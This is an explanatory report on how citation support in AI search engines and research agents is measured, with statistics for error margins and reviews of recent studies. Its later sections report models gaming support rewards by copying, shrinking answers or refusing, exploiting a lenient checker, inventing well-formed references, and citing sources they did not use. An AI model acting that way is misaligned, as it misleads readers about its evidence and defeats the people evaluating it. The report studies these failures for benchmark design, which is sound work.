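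The result also depends on how accurate the human labels are. Thakur and colleagues had an independent person judge 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the original human judge had disagreed. For pairs that the original judge had labelled without help, the new verdict matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time and the original judge's 31%. Some judges had overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. Judges who saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own matched it 72% of the time, compared with 56% when judges labelled without help. The two conditions covered different topics, so seeing the label may not explain the whole increase, but people who label a sample for correction should not see the checker's verdicts.

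### Claims in the same answer are not independent

The margins so far assume that each labelled or scored item is independent, but claims in one answer tend to pass or fail together, as they did in SourceCheckup. They may all cite the same page, so one dead link or misreading causes several failures. Ten claims from one answer therefore provide less information about the system than ten claims from ten answers.

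The formula for correlated votes also applies to claims. Suppose a benchmark pools 5,000 claims from 500 answers, ten from each, and 90% pass. If the claims were independent, the margin of error would be 0.8 points. With a correlation of 0.3 between claims in the same answer, the 5,000 claims are equivalent to 5,000/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1,350, independent claims, and the margin is 1.6 points. If the claims in each answer always passed or failed together, there would be only 500 independent results, and the margin would be 2.6 points.

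A benchmark doesn't have to estimate the correlation itself. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. For a pooled share $\bar p$ of $N$ claims, where $p_{ij}$ is 1 if claim $j$ of answer $i$ passes, the clustered standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i \Big(\sum_j (p_{ij}-\bar p)\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds up the deviations within one answer before squaring them. If the deviations are unrelated, they tend to cancel out, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they all go in the same direction, they add up, making the result larger. The 95% margin is 1.96 times this standard error.

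Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, which has only about three questions per passage, it was 10% larger.

The passing share counts each answer as one unit, so the claims within an answer don't need this adjustment. But answers can also form groups, for instance when a benchmark asks several questions about one document or asks the same system one question many times. The 6,742 pairs in the study by Thakur and colleagues came from only 22 topics. Miller advises publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions.

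Three hundred labelled claims from 30 answers are much less informative than one claim from each of 300 answers, and the second term in the margin of error has to reflect this. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* mentions one solution, which is to average within each group (here, each answer) and then use the group averages. For a passing share under the every-claim rule, people have to judge every claim in each sampled answer.

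When two systems answer the same questions, a benchmark should base the interval for the difference between them on the difference in their scores for each question. The same questions tend to be hard for both systems, and subtracting the scores cancels out this shared difficulty. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 and each system has a margin of 2.4 points, the margin for the difference is also 2.4 points, compared with 3.4 when treating the scores as unrelated. For corrected shares, each system also needs its own labels, for the reason Fiedler's biology test showed.

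### What a report must state

A report that publishes a share should give at least the checker's name and exact version, the full prompt, the threshold, the counting rule and a 95% interval. The version matters because companies change or withdraw hosted models. For this reason, Goo and colleagues published GPT-4o's individual verdicts, so that others can check their figures even if the model's behaviour changes. They also found that cutting passages short can inflate the unsupported rate several times over, so the report should also state how much of each source the checker received.

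If there is a correction, readers also need to know the number of labels, how the sample was drawn, how many people judged each answer and how often they agreed. For the example above, this summary would be enough: "People would find every claim supported in an estimated 88% of answers (95% interval 85.6% to 90.4%). The checker passed 86% of 5,000 answers at a threshold of 0.9 for every claim. The correction uses 300 further answers, chosen at random and labelled by two people who did not see the checker's verdicts." The checker's version and prompt can go in a note.

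Researchers without human labels can still publish a benchmark's raw share, but they should describe it as the share of answers that a particular checker passes. Comparing it with other systems' shares requires at least the same checker, prompt and threshold.

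## What have recent studies found, and how did test conditions shape the figures?

Two studies of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the results of many Google searches, came out in October 2026. The cited pages supported 89% of the claims in one study and 47% of the cited statements that the researchers could check in the other. The studies used different questions and checkers, and compared each claim with different pages. These differences probably explain much of the gap.

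### Trending searches

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They took the queries from Google Trends, which lists popular or rising searches, and used a fresh browser each time so that earlier searches couldn't affect the results. Google showed an overview for 7,583 searches, or 13.7%. Searches phrased as questions got one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the rest.

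A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into claims and compared every claim with all the pages the overview cited. It could check 7,491 overviews containing 98,020 claims.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
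| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree about it | 1.4% |

The study's unsupported rate of 11.0% combines the last three verdicts. In one contradicted claim, an overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The supported share of 89.0% includes vague verdicts, which don't always meet the "according to this source" test. In the instructions to Grok, the example of a vague verdict is a claim that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera, paired with a page that mentions only "several hardware upgrades". If a benchmark required full support, the share would be closer to 84.6%.

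Xu and colleagues also counted whole overviews, so their data show how the counting rules compare on real answers. The first two rows are calculated from their counts.

| Counting rule | Overviews that pass |
|---|---|
| At least one claim has support | 99.1% |
| At least half of the claims have support | 97.3% |
| At least 90% of the claims have support | 61.8% |
| Every claim has support | 41.9% |

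Overviews averaged about 13 claims. As an illustration, if each claim independently had an 89% chance of support, a 13-claim overview would pass the every-claim rule about 22% of the time. The actual share is nearly twice as high. Some overviews are short, which makes the rule easier to pass, and unsupported claims seem to cluster in certain overviews, as they did in SourceCheckup.

Two people tested Grok, the checker, by reviewing 100 of its verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. They confirmed all 60 verdicts of omitted, incorrect or ambiguous, so Grok probably raised few false alarms about the text it was given. The test gives weaker evidence about the failures Grok missed. One of the 20 "clear" verdicts was too generous, which is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25%, and most claims were rated "clear". Grok also overlooked about one in six facts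 when it split the overviews into claims, so some of the overviews that passed in full probably contain facts that nobody checked.

Grok also gave a confidence from 0 to 1 with each verdict, but the paper reports only the verdicts. Applying a threshold would require converting these numbers first, because a confidence of 0.9 in "omitted" means support is probably missing.

### Missing and changing pages

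Xu and colleagues didn't collect pages from Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, which often require a login or block automated visits. These pages made up about 14% of the references. If an overview took a fact only from a YouTube video, Grok found no support for it. The researchers counted 5,658 omitted and incorrect claims in overviews that cited at least one such platform. If the uncollected pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

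That assumption is too generous, because about a quarter of the 5,658 claims contradict a page that Grok did read. Even if a video supported one of these claims, the cited pages would contradict each other, and the study counts such claims as unsupported. Excusing only the omitted claims gives a rate of about 6.7%. It's also unsurprising that 60% of the omitted and incorrect claims came from overviews that cite social platforms. The typical overview has eight references, so about 70% of overviews would cite at least one social page if those pages were spread at random.

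Pages that change after the answer cause a different error. In the study's Climate category, only 48.2% of claims had support. Most overviews in this category answered searches such as "weather today" with figures from Google's own weather data and cited weather sites that update constantly. By the time the researchers' software collected a page, often hours or days later, its numbers had changed. Searches about school closures had the same problem, and leaving out 12 overviews raised support in the Jobs & Education category from 76.9% to 87.7%.

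This barely affects the overall figure, because only 128 overviews were in the Climate category. If they had an average number of claims, dropping them all would lower the unsupported rate from 11.0% to about 10.3%. The effect would be much larger in a benchmark with many questions about weather, prices or live scores, unless it saved each cited page when the answer was generated.

### Written health questions

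*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI Overviews on 3,611 health questions between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and had a median length of 31 words. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of them.

This study is one of the few with an explicit threshold. Its checker, HallOumi, is an open model that returns a probability of support. A sentence passed if any part of any page cited for it gave a probability of at least 0.5. A statement, which was a paragraph or bullet point in the overview, passed if at least half of its factual sentences did. HallOumi processed long pages in overlapping sections, so a length limit didn't cut off evidence near the end.

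HallOumi accepted 47.1% of the statements it could check. In a sample of 100 statements, human coders accepted 67 and HallOumi accepted 54. Agnoli and colleagues corrected for HallOumi's strictness with the standard formula for known error rates and got 56.7%, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. If the 100 statements were a random sample, adding the 13-point difference between the human coders and HallOumi to the original 47.1% would give an estimate of about 60%.

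The way the researchers handled unreadable pages inflates the result. They counted a statement as supported if any readable page supported it, even if another of its pages was unreadable. If no readable page supported it and at least one page was unreadable, they left it out. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how much the uncorrected share depends on which statements are included in the total.

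| Statements in the total | Share supported |
|---|---|
| Cited statements that HallOumi could check | 47.1% |
| All cited statements | 38.8% |
| All factual statements, including those without a citation | 29.0% |

The last row counts claims with no citation or a source that can't be opened as failures, as recommended for the passing share. If the missing pages supported every statement the researchers left out, the share for all cited statements would be 56.5%.

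Health had the highest share of supported claims in the earlier study, at 94.8%, but this figure comes from only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their own questions were harder. Support in their study did fall with complexity, but only from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex. For short questions without follow-ups, it was 49.9%. So neither length nor complexity, as the study measured them, explains much of the gap between the two studies.

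The subject and style of the questions may matter more. The company behind HallOumi had used the same checker on AI Overviews for a New York Times article in April 2026 and found support for 67% of statements, which is 20 points higher, though other parts of the method and Google's system may also have changed. Trending searches are often about a recent event, and a news page may state the answer in nearly the same words, but such a page rarely exists for a question about one patient's symptoms.

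Trending searches are also biased toward certain topics. Just over half of the searches that Xu and colleagues ran were about sports, and only 0.5% were about health. Trending searches show what many people were looking for that day, but another researcher can't repeat the test a month later with the same kind of news. A fixed list of written questions is easier to reuse, and researchers can ask every system the same questions.

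Running the same list of queries again rarely produces the same answers. Many of the trending queries came up again on later days, and when Google showed an overview for the same query on two successive occasions, the text was identical in 0.06% of cases and the set of cited pages in 0.24%. The average was much more stable, since giving each distinct query equal weight changed the supported share only from 89.0% to 89.1%. Thousands of overviews can therefore give a steady figure, even though a single one is weak evidence about the system.

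### The next citation or any citation

The two studies also differed in which pages could support a claim. Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages attached to the statement, while Xu and colleagues, like the SourceCheckup researchers, accepted any page cited in the answer.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much test conditions can matter. The researchers analyzed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 user prompts to models from the same four companies through programming interfaces, which developers use instead of the chat apps.

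The citation directly after a claim supported 30 to 46% of claims. Other pages cited in the same answer supported a substantial share of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the system had found but never cited. At least 15 to 20% had no support in any page the researchers checked. Counting every page the system found would raise the supported share considerably, but a reader who sees only the cited links couldn't confirm the extra claims.

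To protect users' privacy, the researchers used a model from each company to check that company's conversations. Differences between the platforms may therefore partly reflect differences between their checkers.

Citation counts can also depend on whether a system is tested through its app or its programming interface. Grok's answers cited 0.7 pages on average in the donated chats and 5.7 through the programming interface. Claude's averages were 3.5 and 8.2, while ChatGPT's were nearly equal, at 4.0 and 3.8. The prompts and model versions also differed, so the interface may not be the only cause. A test through the programming interface is still a poor guide to what people see in the app unless someone has compared the two.

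Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3 searched the web on 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. A benchmark that scores only answers that used a search would therefore compare the two models on different sets of prompts.

### Research agents

Support was lower in Onweller and colleagues' May 2026 study of research agents. It ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and from 24.4% to 51.4% among three open models.

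A citation scores 0 if the cited page contradicts the claim or lacks the facts to support it, or if the checker is uncertain. Each citation is also treated as covering the uncited sentences before it.

The paper also doesn't make clear how much of each page the checker read when testing support. The relevance test used only the first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. The description of the support test mentions no limit, but both tests received the same page text. If the cut applied to both, the support test would miss any fact further down the page. The beginning of an article usually shows what it is about, so such a cut would produce high relevance and low support, which is the pattern the study found. Models could also produce this pattern by citing suitable pages carelessly, so it remains unclear whether a cut affected the 39 to 77% range.

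The number of questions is also uncertain. According to the paper, the models answered 130. But a model's success rate is the share of questions for which it produced a report with valid citations, and all 14 reported rates are multiples of 1/30. For example, 83.3% is 25 out of 30 and 96.7% is 29 out of 30, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to either figure. Each model therefore probably answered 30 questions. Pixtral Large, an open model, succeeded on only five of them, and its relevance and support scores are consistent with 24 and 19 out of just 37 citations.

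The margins of error are wide because there are so few reports. GPT-5 Mini's reports contained 1,272 cited passages, which would give a margin of about 2.7 points if the passages were independent. If they came from 30 reports, with a correlation of 0.3 between passages in the same report, the margin would be about 10 points.

The support scores also leave out failed reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 68.9% on support but succeeded on 83.3% of the questions, while GPT-5.2 scored 58.8% and succeeded on all of them. If each failed report were counted as having an average number of citations, all unsupported, Haiku's score would drop to about 57%, slightly below GPT-5.2's.

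### More searches, less support?

Onweller and colleagues also limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, which are actions such as running a search. The table shows the share of citations that supported their claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
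| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper's main result is an average fall of about 42 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 lost 62 points and Claude only 22. GPT-5.4 declined unevenly, losing 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and another 20 between 100 and 150.

These percentages may come from very few citations. GPT-5.4's first score could come from as few as 14 citations, with 11 supported, and Claude's last score could be 11 out of 19. The true counts could be multiples of these, and the paper doesn't give the number of questions for this test. If Claude's support fell from 12 out of 15 citations to 11 out of 19, the margin of error for the difference would be about 30 points, more than the fall itself. GPT-5.4's fall is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but it could still reflect a handful of unusual reports.

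The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which models confuse facts when combining many pages. Longer searches may also lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support. A study could separate these explanations by giving models different numbers of pages and having them write about the same set of facts.

### Copies saved during the search

In their August 2026 study of three open-source research agents, Hirsch and colleagues took the source texts from the log of each run instead of from live pages, so the checker read what the system had retrieved. This removes errors from dead links, paywalls and later edits. It also exposes invented links, because an address that the system never retrieved isn't in the log.

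Graders can use a saved copy of a page to check whether the source supported the claim when the system found it, but they need the live page to check whether a reader can confirm the claim now. For the weather searches, they could judge the system fairly only from a saved copy. Outside researchers can rarely get logs of the retrieved pages from commercial products, but they can save the cited pages as soon as an answer appears. If a benchmark uses copies for its main figure, it can report the share of dead links separately.

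Careful handling of the sources didn't lead to high scores. On 20 questions, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The two weaker systems failed for different reasons, which can't be seen from recall alone. MS-Agent's errors were mostly faulty citations, and its reports sometimes cited another model's notes by their internal numbers instead of citing web pages. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

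Tracing errors through each system also shows where they begin. In AI-Q, the step that copied extracts from single pages made mistakes in 3.8% of cases, while the step that combined several pages into notes made mistakes in 70.8% of sentences. Most errors in the final report still arose when the orchestrator assembled it, partly because many faulty notes were left out.

The choice of questions affected AI-Q's recall about as much as the researchers' changes to the system did. Recall was 58.7% on the first 20 questions and 64.5% on all 50. On the same 50 questions, the two changes to the system's instructions and inputs raised recall to 69.6% and 69.7%. Each of these averages has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gain of about 5 points could be due to chance unless a question-by-question comparison shows otherwise.

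### Fixed sources

A benchmark can avoid the web by giving every system the same documents. In *L-CiteEval*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models long texts divided into numbered passages and had them cite the passages by number. Links can't break and pages can't change, so differences in the scores come from the models, the tasks and the checker. However, the test doesn't measure whether a system can find good sources.

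Even with fixed sources, results differed widely between tasks. The citation recall of GPT-4o, now long out of date, was 38.1% on questions about a single document, 58.5% on questions that drew on several, and 82.5% when it had to find one planted fact in a long text. Its overall score could therefore vary by tens of points depending on the mix of tasks. The checker was a version of DeBERTa, which can be very strict, so the lower figures may understate its recall.

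### Newer models

Some results cover newer models than those in the May study, but they measure something slightly different. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) examined the main conclusions of research reports. For each conclusion, one model searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A third model then scored the conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that it was materially stronger than the evidence justified.

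The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more, with the lowest and highest results from four sets of questions.

| System | Overstated conclusions |
|---|---|
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 23–32% |
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 25–27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

Subtracting these figures from 100% doesn't give the share of supported citations. A conclusion with three supporting citations can still count as overstated if a fourth document, cited elsewhere in the report, limits it to certain conditions. The study also selects conclusions, which are easier to exaggerate than dates or names. The figures therefore can't show whether support has improved since May, but they show large differences between current systems under the same test.

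GPT Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. For the others, it must have relied on search extracts or on what it had learned in training. Checking its citations against the full pages can therefore turn up qualifications that were missing from the text it retrieved. Full pages are the fairer basis for a benchmark of what readers can verify, because readers see the full page when they open a link.

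## Does a high share mean that the answers can be trusted?

Even a perfectly accurate passing share doesn't establish that the claims are true or that the answers are useful. The share can also rise while the answers get worse, particularly if developers use it to train the system.

### Supported but false

A checker that judges whether a passage supports a claim is a poor judge of whether the claim is true. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues ran their checker on 843 items from PubMedQA, each labelled with a study's yes or no conclusion. The checker's verdicts matched those labels hardly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.02. The researchers call this "the intended result", because the checker is meant to judge only support.

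The test is modest evidence, because a checker that didn't work at all on biomedical questions would have had the same kappa, although this one separated supported from unsupported claims well on SciFact. The test also doesn't measure how often supported claims are false. On TruthfulQA, far more of GopherCite's answers were supported than were truthful and informative, but that benchmark's questions target common misconceptions, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

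*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defends measuring support alone, as Bohnet and colleagues do, on the grounds that readers can judge the source for themselves. This argument works for the hot dog ranking, because the page would have made most readers suspicious. It works less well for a medical claim that only a specialist can assess. A benchmark can partly address this by including questions with known answers and reporting the share of answers that are both correct and supported.

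### Citing a source without using it

A model may have learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, state this from memory, and then cite a retrieved page that happens to contain the same fact. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such a citation correct but unfaithful. Faithful and unfaithful citations look identical, so the researchers had to alter the sources to tell the two kinds apart.

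The researchers used Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from retrieved passages and cite them. For each question, the model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't support any answer, so a model that relied on the content of its sources should have ignored it.

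When the phrase was in a randomly chosen passage, Command R+ cited that passage 12% of the time. The share was 57% for passages the model had identified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the pasted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead. Citations moved in this way for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

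The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another claim. The model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79 to 90% of the time with the pasted words and 100% of the time without them, because the researchers had picked passages that it cited. The high rate with the pasted words therefore doesn't show that they had an effect. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the pasted words accounted for 11 to 20%.

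These rates are far below 57%, but the studies used different models. Wallat and colleagues also calculated their rates only from cases in which the model repeated its original statement, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. Neither figure should be quoted as a general rate for language models.

The tests show that models sometimes choose sources by matching words, but they don't directly count citations that are correct but unfaithful. For example, a plot summary that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't support the claim about *The Dark Knight*, so a strict checker would fail the citation anyway. Khan and Bhuyan also mention that a model told to answer only from the passages may just be following that instruction when it cites one that contains the words of its claim.

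Whether the model used its source matters most when readers rely on the citation instead of checking the answer. Wallat and colleagues give the examples of law and medicine, where the documents can be too complex for a reader to judge and people may trust an answer because it seems to come from those documents. It also matters when a source changes, because a system that answers from memory could keep giving the old figure with a link to the corrected page.

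A benchmark can test for this by altering the relevant fact in a cited passage. A model that used the passage should change its answer or rely on other evidence. Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to be enough to make it faithful to the passages. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. None was clearly more faithful than the original, and one was 3 points worse on the set of web pages. However, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

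### Good and bad sources

An anonymous forum post and a medical guideline can support the same claim equally well. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores the cited pages without using the text of the answer. The study put 100 questions to eight language models, three AI search tools and Google's ordinary search, and collected 3,996 sources. Another language model rated each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three cover the content (relevance, accuracy and neutrality). The other five cover how recent the page is, whether its author and owner are identifiable and accountable, the reputation of the site, and whether advertisements get in the way.

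GPT-5 came first on SourceBench with a weighted score of 89.1 out of 100. The other eleven systems scored between 78.3 and 83.4, with Google's ordinary search in seventh place. GPT-5 did especially well on accountability and reputation, but its sources were slightly less relevant than Google's. A system can therefore cite respectable pages that don't quite answer the question. A high score is also no evidence that the pages support the claims. Research on Google's AI Overviews likewise found that the quality of sources was largely independent of whether they supported the claims.

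The rankings below GPT-5 should be read with some caution. Two graduate students rated only 45 pages by hand, and the model's ratings differed from theirs by 0.37 to 0.91 points on average, depending on the measure. The examples in the model's instructions came from the same 45 pages, so its errors on new pages could be larger. One of the researchers is also affiliated with the company that owns Gensee, the search tool in third place.

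Jin and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their conclusion that good sources lead to good answers. On one set of questions with known answers, GPT-5 had the best sources and the most correct answers. But GPT-4o, whose sources ranked fourth overall, had the fewest correct answers of the nine systems compared. The better argument for measuring source quality is that readers care about it whether or not the answer is right. A benchmark could report the passing share separately for official, academic, news and user-written pages.

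### Confident answers about the news

A system's own confidence is a poor substitute for any of these checks. In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools, as Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The task should have been easy, because they chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in the first three results.

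The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, with rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, according to Columbia Journalism Review. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but signalled doubt only 15 times, and Fortune (2025) adds that it never declined to answer. The tools are long out of date, and few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt, so the figures don't estimate how often everyday citations fail. They do show why a passing share should be based on a checker's score instead of the tone of the answer.

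Some of the tools linked to syndicated or copied versions of an article instead of the original. A copy contains the same words, so it would pass a test of whether the cited page supports the answer. In the Tow Center's test, linking to a copy counts as a misattribution because the publisher that did the reporting doesn't get the credit or the visit.

### Refusing more and writing less

Refusing difficult questions is the easiest way to raise a score without improving any answer. In the Tow Center's test, Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered. TechSpot reports that one tool gave 96 answers, of which 16 were completely correct, 14 partly correct and 66 completely wrong. Each tool was asked 200 questions, so this must be Copilot. It was completely wrong on 69% of the questions it answered, but on only 33% of all 200. Neither error rate is very informative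 without the share of questions that Copilot answered, which was 48%.

Declining to answer some questions doesn't always improve the citations in the remaining answers. In the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, NeevaAI gave no answer to 22.7% of questions, while the other three search engines declined less than 0.5%. Even so, NeevaAI's citation precision was 72.0%, well below Bing Chat's 89.5%.

A system can also answer every question but leave out whatever is hard to source. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shows how readily models learn this and other shortcuts when training rewards them for support. The reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker scores at 0.5 or more for support. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on a set of factual questions. The last column is the share of expected short answers that its responses contained.

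| Training | Sentences that pass | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| Same, with a penalty for changing too much | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

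With the reward alone, the score rose to almost 99%, but answers shrank to a fifth of their length and contained far fewer of the expected facts. Adding penalties only led to other shortcuts. With a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer nearly two thirds of the questions and still scored higher than the original model.

"Empty" sentences are ones that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. A benchmark can find them by rerunning the checker with the question in place of the source. Counting the supported claims in each answer would reveal the shrinking answers, and comparing those answers with a set of expected facts would show whether the missing claims mattered.

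### Copying, and adding citations

Copying raises the score because a copied sentence almost always has support. Let $\rho$ be the share of sentences that a model copies, $s_c$ the share of copied sentences that pass and $s_a$ the share of the model's own sentences that pass. The overall share is then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

On one dataset that Pham and colleagues examined, $s_c$ was 98.1% and $s_a$ was 87.8%, according to human labels. A model with those rates could raise its score by ten points by copying everything, without making what it writes itself any more reliable.

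Copying is sometimes appropriate. A lawyer may prefer the exact words of a statute, and Pham and colleagues accept that the plain reward suits such uses. To inform both readers who want copied text and readers who don't, a benchmark can report the share of text that is copied and the share of the model's own sentences that pass the threshold.

If a claim passes when any one of its sources does, adding citations can raise the share that pass even when the new sources are irrelevant. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 5% of irrelevant pages. A claim with one irrelevant link has a 5% chance of passing, but a claim with ten has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the errors are independent). The extra links lower citation precision, because nearly all of them contribute nothing.

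The number of citations is an even worse target. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. Citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer, while the share of answers that included the required yes or no fell from 90% to 11%. Accuracy over all questions dropped from 50% to 7%. A simpler explanation than the one in the paper is that the model learned to fill the 256-token limit on answers, and the yes or no came at the end, where it was cut off. Sahoo and Shenk conclude instead that the model learned to avoid committing itself, but they acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations without a test that allows longer answers.

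Their audit of the citations is more useful for a benchmark. Every case name they extracted from the trained model's answers to held-out questions passed a format check, which doesn't establish that any of the cases exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that invented references are hard to design out of a test because any model asked to support a claim can cheat by making up a well-formed reference. The paper also warns that a checker that searches the live web can become less reliable over time, which is a reason to recheck a sample of old citations.

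### Training against the checker

A system trained on a checker's verdicts may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this with medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded a model for meeting lists of criteria, not for citations, but the same method can be applied to citations. They used one language model to judge the answers during training and a panel of three stronger models only for evaluation.

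When GPT-4o mini was the training checker, the scores it gave kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Among the criteria it had newly accepted since the previous evaluation, the share that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

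The model exploited mistakes that are familiar from citation checking. The checker accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, only implied what they needed to state, or covered a related topic instead. The two training checkers made these mistakes in similar proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. A second checker kept out of training is a good safeguard, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the first, so a sample of human labels is still necessary.

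A better checker doesn't fix a poor target either. Judges who compared whole answers without the list of criteria preferred the original model to the one trained with the stronger checker. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Training a system against the checker also makes thresholds based on conformal calibration less reliable, because the system learns to produce unsupported citations that score higher than the unsupported ones that people labelled. Goo and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Until someone solves it, a developer would have to label new citations and reset the threshold after each round of training.

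### Do better citations make answers less useful?

Liu and colleagues are often cited for finding that helpful answers have worse citations. In early 2023, they put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human raters scored each answer's usefulness from 1 to 5 and then checked its citations.

| Search engine | Perceived usefulness | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
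| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Usefulness had a correlation of −0.96 with precision and −0.53 with recall. The four systems' averages in the table are enough to reproduce both numbers, even though the data covers thousands of answers. Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, and the correlation with recall depends almost entirely on YouChat. Perplexity had the highest recall and the second-highest usefulness. The raters also judged usefulness before they saw any citations, so an answer got no credit for being easy to verify.

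The proposed explanation is more convincing than the correlation. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which made its citations accurate but sometimes left the question unanswered. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it repeated two correctly cited statements about biological evolution. YouChat gave a relevant answer with no citations. Liu and colleagues nevertheless expected future systems to be both useful and well cited.

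Newer results from Pham and colleagues support them. Two language models acted as judges, comparing whole answers from before and after training. They didn't prefer the trained version for any of the ordinary methods, although each method raised the share of supported sentences. Pham and colleagues then changed the reward so that a sentence earned credit only if the model had written it itself, it added something to the question, and the passages supported it. Across four models and five sets of questions, the typical error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences among them rose by 46%. The judges rated these answers about as highly as the originals.

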